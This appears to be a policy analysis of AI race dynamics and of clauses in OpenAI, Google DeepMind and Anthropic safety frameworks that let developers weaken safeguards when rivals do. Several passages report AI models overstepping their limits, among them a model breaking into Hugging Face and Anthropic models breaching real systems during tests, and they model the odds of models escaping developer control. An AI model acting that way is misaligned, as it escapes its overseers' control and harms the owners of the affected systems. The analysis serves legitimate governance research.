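The most doubtful assumption for AI is that a developer gains only a little by racing while its rivals hold back. If the gain is large, many developers prefer to race whatever their rivals do, and talking no longer helps. This preference may also differ between developers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between two states, notes that a frontrunner may pause from a position of strength while a laggard is tempted to cut corners. If the laggard would race regardless, a leader that knows this may race too, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint.

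The model also gives each player a single move, whereas companies can see how their rivals behave and change course. That ability should make restraint easier, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that keep developing until they choose to stop for good, each suspecting that the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria. Trust must be high for it to be very unlikely that two rational firms race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that before stopping itself.

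Baliga and Sjöström also assume that each player would rather race than hold back alone. This may be wrong if a disaster would ruin everyone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that both stop earning profits if either causes a disaster. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the risk is high enough, that firm does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. A developer that believes it is in this position can't justify racing on the grounds that its rival won't slow down.

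Two other assumptions seem less serious. The model treats each player as a single decision-maker, although a company's executives, investors and staff may disagree. It also assumes the players' costs are independent, but AI developers see much of the same evidence of danger and so probably have related costs. Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold even if a common factor affects both players' costs, provided enough differences remain.

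### Hidden progress, lasting leads and interested estimates

AI companies usually have internal models that outsiders can't see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a case in which rivals see a model only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L(1−g), where L is the lag and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's top speed. With a six-month lag and safety progress at half of top speed, the lead equals three months of work at top speed. The rival can't close it while both race, because neither can exceed top speed. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain mutual restraint only if the lag is short enough. Secrecy also makes it hard for a developer that is holding back to reassure its rival. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on internal progress.

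If a developer believes a lead will last, it needs more confidence that its rival will hold back before it does the same. In the stag hunt, if racing alone is worth 3.8 instead of 3, the confidence needed rises from 67 to 91 percent. If racing alone is worth more than 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence is enough. If racing alone is still worth 3, but a developer that holds back alone falls behind for good and gets −2 instead of 0, the threshold is 80 percent. Some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived, but a developer that disagrees will act on its own view, even if it is wrong.

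The people estimating a rival's intentions may also gain from a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that American actors have largely created the story of a race with China, and that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. They think China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the story becomes widely accepted. Their evidence is mostly about public conduct, so it can't rule out a secret programme.

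Their argument is about countries, but companies have a similar problem. The executives who judge whether a rival is about to race are often the same people who want to release the next model. Even a small bias can matter. If an unbiased estimate would be 0.72 but A's executives arrive at 0.65, A races. B then races in response, which makes A's estimate look right.

### Whether it pays to move first

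A developer may drop restraint early because, if it waits for proof that its rival has defected, it may already be behind. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the related argument that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down later and use part of that lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and that the American government would use its lead for safety. The argument against dropping restraint early is that it makes the rival more likely to defect by giving it a new reason to race.

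The two-thirds threshold ignores this effect, because it treats B's choice as fixed. Suppose instead that each developer can respond to the other's first choice, but only after a fraction x of the race has passed. If A races first, a B that was holding back starts racing at that point. If A holds back and B turns out to be racing, A switches then too. Averaged over the whole race, holding back first is worth 4p + 2(1−p)(1−x) to A, and racing first is worth p(2+x) + 2(1−p). Holding back is at least as good when

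p ≥ 2x/(2+x).

| Share of the race that passes before anyone can respond | Confidence in the rival that restraint requires |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 67% |

A's confidence of 0.65, which led it to race in the one-move game, is now enough for restraint unless about 96 percent of the race will be over before anyone can respond. But if the first lead is decisive, so that neither developer can ever make up for a bad first choice, the threshold returns to two-thirds, as if nobody could respond. So a developer that drops its restraint early needs to believe either that its rival is very likely to race or that a short head start would settle the outcome.

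The opposing argument also has a limit. If B was going to race anyway, A's restraint didn't influence it, and A lost ground while it held back. The calculation includes this loss, but A still has to estimate how likely it is, which the secrecy and bias described above make difficult.

The simulated AI race of Fernández Domingos and Han offers a little evidence that a developer may drop restraint before its rival does. In their model of which strategies would spread in a population, the most successful strategy at a maximum risk of 60 percent, under standard settings, was to open with Unsafe and then copy the competitor. Two players using this strategy play Unsafe in every round, although either would switch to Safe if the other did. Human participants who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later, though this was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. But a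 lead of half a step won the whole prize in that game, so it favoured moving first much more than a race in which the runner-up still has a business.

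## Clauses that let a developer lower safeguards when a rival does

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival built a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The first version of its safety framework, from 2023, had no such provision. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen developers with a safety framework compared their own risks with those of rivals' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit.

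In principle, such a clause could support restraint the way matching does in a repeated game. A rival has less to gain from cutting safeguards if it knows that others will follow. Naval treaties between the world wars had similar clauses, which let a signatory exceed its limits if another country built too many ships. But depending on how it is written, a clause can also spread one developer's defection to all the others.

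### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it sets a High threshold, at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical threshold, at which a model could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

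The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model above either threshold without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then require less of itself in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

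OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already defected, so it can't use the clause merely because it expects one to. Karnofsky's sample wording was looser, since a rival only had to be close to building a more capable model. Rigorous confirmation takes time, and restraint is harder to sustain when a defector can benefit for longer before anyone responds. Confirmation would be especially hard for a model that the rival hasn't released. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the change, mentions only released models, but the framework itself also covers unreleased ones.

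OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in risk. When the potential harms are this large, even an increase that sounds small could matter a lot. For instance, if weaker safeguards raised the chance of a $200 billion cyberattack by one percentage point, the expected cost would rise by $2 billion.

The early models for escape clauses didn't specify when a developer must restore its safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival partly fills that gap, because OpenAI has to raise its safeguards again if the rival's become as good. But if the rival never improves, OpenAI's reduction can be permanent. The clause also doesn't specify how much more protective OpenAI must be.

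The framework does not name a separate decision-maker for the clause, so the chief executive or a delegate would presumably decide as usual, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without its advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree that the rival's safeguards are worse or that the other conditions hold.

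OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models above the thresholds, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI could then argue that it had applied its normal standard, so it didn't need to announce an adjustment or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal the rival's influence on the decision.

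### Whether OpenAI has used the clause, and whether it will keep it

If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge any adjustment, using the clause should leave a public record. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used it for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model's safeguards are sufficient under the framework and doesn't cite any rival as a reason to require less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the model came out on 3 September, reports that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections. These documents don't rule out an adjustment for an earlier model, which OpenAI could have announced elsewhere.

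It is also unclear whether the clause will survive. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's announcement that day described changes to monitoring, alignment and security, but didn't mention the clause. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still judging Astra under the existing framework.

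OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its obligations under California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Under this framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and there is no explicit exception for what rivals do. In announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

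If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the older framework, it would still have to meet the newer one. That may not constrain it much, because OpenAI largely decides for itself which risks are acceptable. OpenAI might also be able to widen the older framework's clause without explaining why. California requires it to justify material changes to its framework within 30 days, but OpenAI designates the newer document as its framework under that law, so the requirement probably doesn't apply to the older one.

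### How other developers compare themselves with rivals

Google DeepMind didn't mention rivals' models in its first framework, published in May 2024. In February 2025 it wrote that it might adopt the framework's protocols only if other organisations adopted similar ones, which could have made the whole policy conditional on rivals. Williams and colleagues note that it removed this line in September 2025 but kept narrower comparisons.

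Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) makes comparisons with other developers' models part of the ordinary judgement of whether a risk is acceptable. When Google assesses its safeguards against misuse, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. Its protection against theft of a model's weights can also count as adequate if it matches the security of similar models.

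These provisions are much easier to satisfy than OpenAI's clause because they don't require Google to rigorously confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak, announce that it has relied on this, or stay more protective than the rival. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of GovAI's team, welcomed the higher security standard that the April version recommends for models open to dangerous misuse. But Google may accept security below that standard, because matching similar models can be enough.

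Google is stricter about models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Its list of considerations for deploying them doesn't include rivals' safeguards, although the comparison with rivals' security still applies. The omission seems sensible, since a model that escapes human control can do damage whether or not someone else's model has also escaped.

Some developers compare themselves with rivals at an earlier stage, when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Williams and colleagues describe three such policies as they stood in October 2025:

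- Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe wouldn't occur without "this particular model".
- Microsoft considered how much a model added to available tools, including open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download).
- Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond other public research or existing tools, which might include other models.

If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, Meta's test, taken literally, would count neither as critical, because neither is essential to the attack. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Anthropic, the remaining company on their list, has had several versions of a clause about rivals. The list doesn't include xAI.

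An early comparison may also be harder for outsiders to notice, because if a rival's release puts a developer's model below the threshold, the safeguard is never required and the developer has no need to lower it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem by measuring how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that rivals' later releases can't change.

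The law is unclear about which comparisons are allowed. Williams and colleagues think the EU's code permits a company to compare its security with that of open models, but they are less sure about comparing other safeguards.

### Why holding back may prevent little harm

Suppose developer B publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Anyone can download it, and B can't take it back. Developer A has an equally capable model with strict safeguards. If A's model refuses to help a terrorist, the terrorist can use B's instead, so A's safeguards may prevent very few attacks.

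Those safeguards still have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It also expects Astra's safety checks to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If attackers can use an unrestricted model while defenders struggle with a restricted one, A's safeguards could help the attackers. A might prevent more harm by relaxing them and spending the savings on guarding against dangers that no other public model already poses.

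This is the most persuasive form of the argument from marginal risk. Similar reasoning exists in other industries, such as the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But that principle uses good practice as the standard, while the AI clauses let a developer measure itself against a careless rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

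The argument also requires almost everyone who would misuse A's model to switch to B's. Some may not know that B's model can help them, and others may lack the hardware or skill to run it. If 90 of 100 would-be attackers know about B's model and 90 percent of those can use it, 81 can switch, but A's safeguards still stop the other 19. A's model may also help attackers who already have B's, if the two models are good at different parts of the task.

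A also has less reason to relax its safeguards if B offers its model only through its own website. B could add safeguards later, or a government could force it to, and A's safeguards would then matter again.

### Why the added risk may be larger than it looks

To use such a clause, a developer has to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. It may struggle to judge these things even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

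Judging a rival's model is even harder. The rival's published test results may exaggerate the model's abilities or rely on different methods. A developer can send dangerous requests to a public model and see whether it refuses, but this won't show whether the rival monitors conversations and bans people who misuse the model. A developer can therefore easily underestimate a rival's safeguards, and has an incentive to do so when under competitive pressure.

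Uncertainty should also affect the two judgements differently. If A isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous, the cautious approach is to assume it is, as OpenAI has done when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But if A makes the same assumption about B's model, it is closer to having grounds to lower its own safeguards. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation helps prevent this mistake. Companies can cooperate on tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but a rival that neglects safeguards may be less willing to let competitors inspect them.

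Even an accurate comparison may not justify lowering safeguards, because some harms are accidents rather than deliberate misuse by people who could switch to another model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice and "AI psychosis", in which using a chatbot appears to harm someone's mental health. If A relaxes its safeguards because B did, A's users are at risk as well as B's. OpenAI's clause doesn't cover most such accidents, because it applies only to severe harm from three kinds of capability.

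Loss of control is more relevant to the clause. If two unsafe models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping their developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent. With five such models, it is about 4.9 percent. Escaped models might also help one another. Smaller failures have already happened at more than one company. Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

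Courts may also have to decide who is responsible when several companies could each have caused the same harm. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the fatal disease. Each company can argue that the worker would have become ill without its contribution, but some courts would hold all five liable. A developer that removes a safeguard it once thought necessary would also struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. Fear of lawsuits may therefore discourage developers from using these clauses.

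The effects on the whole industry could be worse than any one company's decision suggests. A single careless developer could give several others grounds to lower their safeguards at once. Standards could also decline slowly, through a series of reductions that each seem too small to matter.

### An example with three developers

In this hypothetical example, developers A, B and C have equally capable models. Out of every 100 dangerous requests, A's safeguards block 90, B's block 80 and C's block 60. Each developer watches only one rival: A watches B, B watches C, and C watches A. A developer may lower its safeguards if its rival's are less protective, as long as it still blocks at least 2 more requests per 100 than the rival. Each reduction is limited to 5 requests per 100, so that no single reduction seems to increase the risk meaningfully.

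B blocks 62 dangerous requests in 100 after four reductions, and A blocks 64 after six. Both are still more protective than the rival they cite, and C hasn't changed anything. But A now lets through 36 dangerous requests in 100, up from 10. If each company receives 100 such requests, the total getting through rises from 70 to 114.

The harm depends on how easily attackers switch models. If they had all been using C's model from the start, 40 percent of their requests would have succeeded both before and after the change, so A and B would have done no harm by lowering their safeguards. If they all stay with the model they already use, the number of successful requests rises by 63 percent.

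Each of A's six reductions lets through at most 5 extra requests in 100, but together they let through 26. OpenAI's clause doesn't specify whether the company should compare the risk with its level just before the latest reduction or before the first one. If the company always compares it with the level just before the latest reduction, it could miss the overall increase.

So far, C's level has acted as a floor. That changes if the developers misjudge one another. Suppose each underestimates its rival's safeguards by 5 because it can't see all of them. B thinks C blocks 55 requests instead of 60, so it lowers its own level to 57. It believes it is 2 ahead of C, but it is actually 3 behind. A thinks B blocks 52, so it drops to 54. C then thinks A blocks 49, which allows C to drop from 60 to 51. The same thing can happen again in each round. (The limit of 5 per reduction only slows the process,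 so the table leaves it out.)

| | B blocks | A blocks | C blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| After one round | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| After two rounds | 48 | 45 | 42 |
| After three rounds | 39 | 36 | 33 |

Every time a developer lowers its safeguards, it believes it is still more protective than the rival it cites. Safeguards keep falling as long as developers underestimate their rivals' safeguards, on average, by more than the margin they promise to keep. A bigger margin would stop the decline, but OpenAI's clause doesn't set a minimum margin.

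In this version, lowering safeguards does harm even if attackers always choose the least protected model. That model blocked 60 of every 100 requests at the start but only 33 after three rounds. Each developer treated its rival's safeguards as fixed, but its own reductions gave the next developer a reason to lower its own further.

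## How Anthropic rewrote its commitment to pause

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in tying its safeguards to what rivals do. OpenAI kept its general commitments and added an exception, but in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop when its safeguards fell short. It replaced that promise with narrower promises to delay, which apply only if its competitors are far behind or demonstrably careful.

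### What the earlier versions promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set stricter safeguards for more capable models, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, came to apply mainly to models that could help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releasing new models whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could develop the safeguards they required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

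Anthropic's commitment to pause had an exception from the start. In 2023, the company wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

The October 2024 version broadened the exception so that any other developer could trigger it. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. It still had to conclude that a particular rival was dangerous before it could lower its requirements.

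Anthropic also eased several smaller requirements in these years. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that it once finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained that the main danger at that level was many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. None of Anthropic's stated reasons for these changes involved a competitor.

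### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for the most dangerous models. For a model that could help an expert-backed team create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could jailbreak or steal it. This would probably mean the second-highest of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to send governments recommendations for detecting such threats.

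Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It describes its previous policy as a commitment to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. That description leaves out the 2024 exception, which makes the old commitment sound more rigid than it was.

Two new kinds of document replace some of the old requirements. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal just because it is falling short. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous the company's models are and whether their benefits justify the risks.

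Anthropic might decide that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justify continuing partly by what rivals' systems already do. In that case, its Risk Report must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to raise the alarm and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the board, must both explicitly approve the report. OpenAI's clause has no such requirement.

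The promises that depend on rivals are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors":

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
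| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a similar argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as long as this takes |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

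In version 3.0, "highly capable" referred to a model that could take over the work of a large team of leading researchers, or speed it up enormously, in a field such as weapons development or AI itself. In practice, Anthropic would look for a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

Appendix A also settles when restraint must resume, unlike the early models for escape clauses. Anthropic's promises apply whenever their conditions hold, so if careless competitors became careful and could show it, Anthropic would again have to match them.

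### Two cases under the old and new texts

Suppose first that Anthropic is clearly ahead, its new model can do the work of its entire research staff, and its safeguards are inadequate. Both the old and new policies require Anthropic to hold back. It can't use the old policy's exception because no rival is near the threshold, and the new policy's first promise in Appendix A covers this case.

If a model could help experts design a new pathogen but couldn't do much AI research, the old policy would still require safeguards before Anthropic went ahead. Appendix A would not require a delay, because the model wouldn't count as highly capable.

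The new promise also requires less evidence to end than to take effect. It applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops *believing* that it has a significant lead. A rumour about a competitor's training run could therefore end a delay three months in. The old exception required Anthropic to conclude that the competitor also lacked equivalent safeguards.

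Now suppose Anthropic is level with a less careful rival. Under the old policy, it holds back by default, but it can invoke the exception if the rival poses a serious risk, and must then publicly acknowledge the danger. Under the new policy, neither promise to delay applies, so Anthropic can continue, although it may have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report and get approval from the board and the trust. Both policies therefore let it keep up with the rival, and the new one may involve more people in the decision.

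The two policies differ most when Anthropic can't tell how careful a rival is. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to maintain its restraint until it had grounds to relax it. The new policy requires restraint only once Anthropic has strong evidence about its competitors, so it can proceed when it is uncertain. Such uncertainty may be the usual situation, since developers see little of each other's safeguards.

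The second promise is especially fragile because it requires evidence about *every* relevant competitor. Suppose four careful competitors are about to have highly capable models, and Anthropic has a 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, independently of the others. Its chance of getting strong evidence about all four is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so the promise would fail to apply about three times in four even though every competitor was careful.

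### Later versions and the threshold Anthropic has met

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, leaves the three scenarios in Appendix A unchanged. It keeps two sentences added in April, in which Anthropic explains that it may also take precautions in other situations and "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. These sentences express an intention but create no duty, and Anthropic acknowledged at the time that it had always been free to take such steps.

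Other changes affected who can check the company's reasoning. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to share unredacted reports with all its regular-clearance staff. At least 200 employees now receive them, and the rest get a lightly redacted version.

Anthropic also redefined "highly capable", which determines when Appendix A's promises to delay can apply. A model now qualifies if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic can reach in either of two ways:

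- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each tripled in a normal year, their combined effect would grow ninefold. Two such years would give an 81-fold increase, which a developer would have to achieve in a single year.

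The July version also specified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace was steady or slowing. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. That reason concerns danger rather than competitors, but the exclusion makes the condition harder to meet.

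Anthropic nevertheless decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company announced this on 10 November in an amendment to its prospectus, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold by itself.

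METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the unredacted report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's wider investigation that they had crossed it by early November.

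The determination probably satisfies the first half of the "Anthropic in the lead" scenario, depending on how soon the expected models arrive. The second half is much less likely to hold, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and OpenAI has been close enough to the frontier that Anthropic would struggle to show this. The second scenario would require strong evidence that every such competitor can argue that it has contained catastrophic risk. So Anthropic has apparently reached the situation Appendix A was written for, but does not have to delay anything.

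Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Karnofsky thought the safeguards for it would have to withstand attacks by state-backed groups, and that Anthropic couldn't meet that standard in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. The old and new thresholds are worded differently, and Anthropic would have been under pressure to decide that it hadn't crossed the old one. But without the rewrite, it might have had to choose in November between a long pause and publicly invoking its exception.

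Anthropic did delay its next model, though Appendix A didn't require it to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company postponed training by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment, and that it might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the decision proactive and not a response to an incident. This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down on its own without having promised to, but only the company decides for how long.

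### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. The first was that it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. They had passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

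This undermined an important part of the original plan. Karnofsky wrote that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough to leave time to prevent serious danger, but late enough for the evidence to persuade the world.

Anthropic's second reason was that governments had acted slowly and come to care more about competitiveness and growth. The third was that a company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. RAND's highest security level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

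Karnofsky was more explicit about what a company would lose by pausing alone. He expected that it would look deluded in the current political climate and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thought governments would pay more attention to a call for restraint from a company that was winning the race. Anthropic similarly argues in the policy that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

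Some critics had worried that Anthropic was signalling it would defect first in a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky replied that the situation wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also see it as an opportunity. What matters is whether those companies would accept a *mutual* pause. If they prefer an open race even to that, Anthropic can't restrain them by promising to match their conduct. Karnofsky didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check which they would prefer.

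He could imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, and had described them in a private document, but he wasn't confident that he could turn them into a good commitment. He also wouldn't want Anthropic to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

In favor of the rewrite, Karnofsky argues that people work harder towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be such a goal, whereas he thinks the old policy's more distant security requirements mostly distorted priorities. Some early evidence suggests that the new approach can work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by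 January 2027, but it finished in October 2026. This is only one goal, though, and it didn't require the company to give up a product or a lead over rivals.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

One critic of the rewrite reported that Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors do to him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The employees reportedly contrasted the policy with Anthropic's vaguer assurances about not advancing AI capabilities, and told the critic to hold the company to the policy. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because they expected Anthropic to pause. This critic thought they had understandably expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove its if-then commitments.

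Karnofsky replied that such accounts probably had some truth to them, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what or who had relied on it. He thought people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and he would never have agreed that only its details could change.

The private conversations are hard to verify, but the published texts settle part of the dispute. Anthropic called the policy a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so readers were right to think it had promised to stop by default. Anyone who told them it would stop *whatever its rivals did* was overstating the promise, at least from October 2024, when Anthropic added the broader exception. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it didn't violate the document's terms, but it did withdraw an assurance it had encouraged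 people to rely on.

A more general objection is that a promise gives little assurance if its maker can revise it once keeping it becomes a disadvantage. In the stag hunt from earlier, suppose a rival will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that Anthropic will too, and that it would put the chance at 50 percent without a promise. If the rival thinks the promise has a probability k of being binding and otherwise makes no difference, its confidence is k + 0.5(1−k). The rival will therefore hold back only if k is at least one-third.

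So a promise can be useful even if it isn't certain to be kept. But a rival that has watched Anthropic withdraw one promise before it took effect has reason to lower its estimate of k, including for the promises in Appendix A. Karnofsky saw those promises as a way to signal intentions, not as a solution to the coordination problem, and he thought stricter ones would be dangerous because Anthropic knows so little about its competitors' safeguards.

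Critics also questioned the argument that careful developers must keep up with careless ones. A developer that keeps up by moving just as fast and accepting the same risks is no longer careful. Anthropic can reply that it still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and report its risks publicly. The argument then depends on how much those measures achieve compared with what its rivals do. For the most dangerous models, Anthropic admits it can't guarantee safety on its own.

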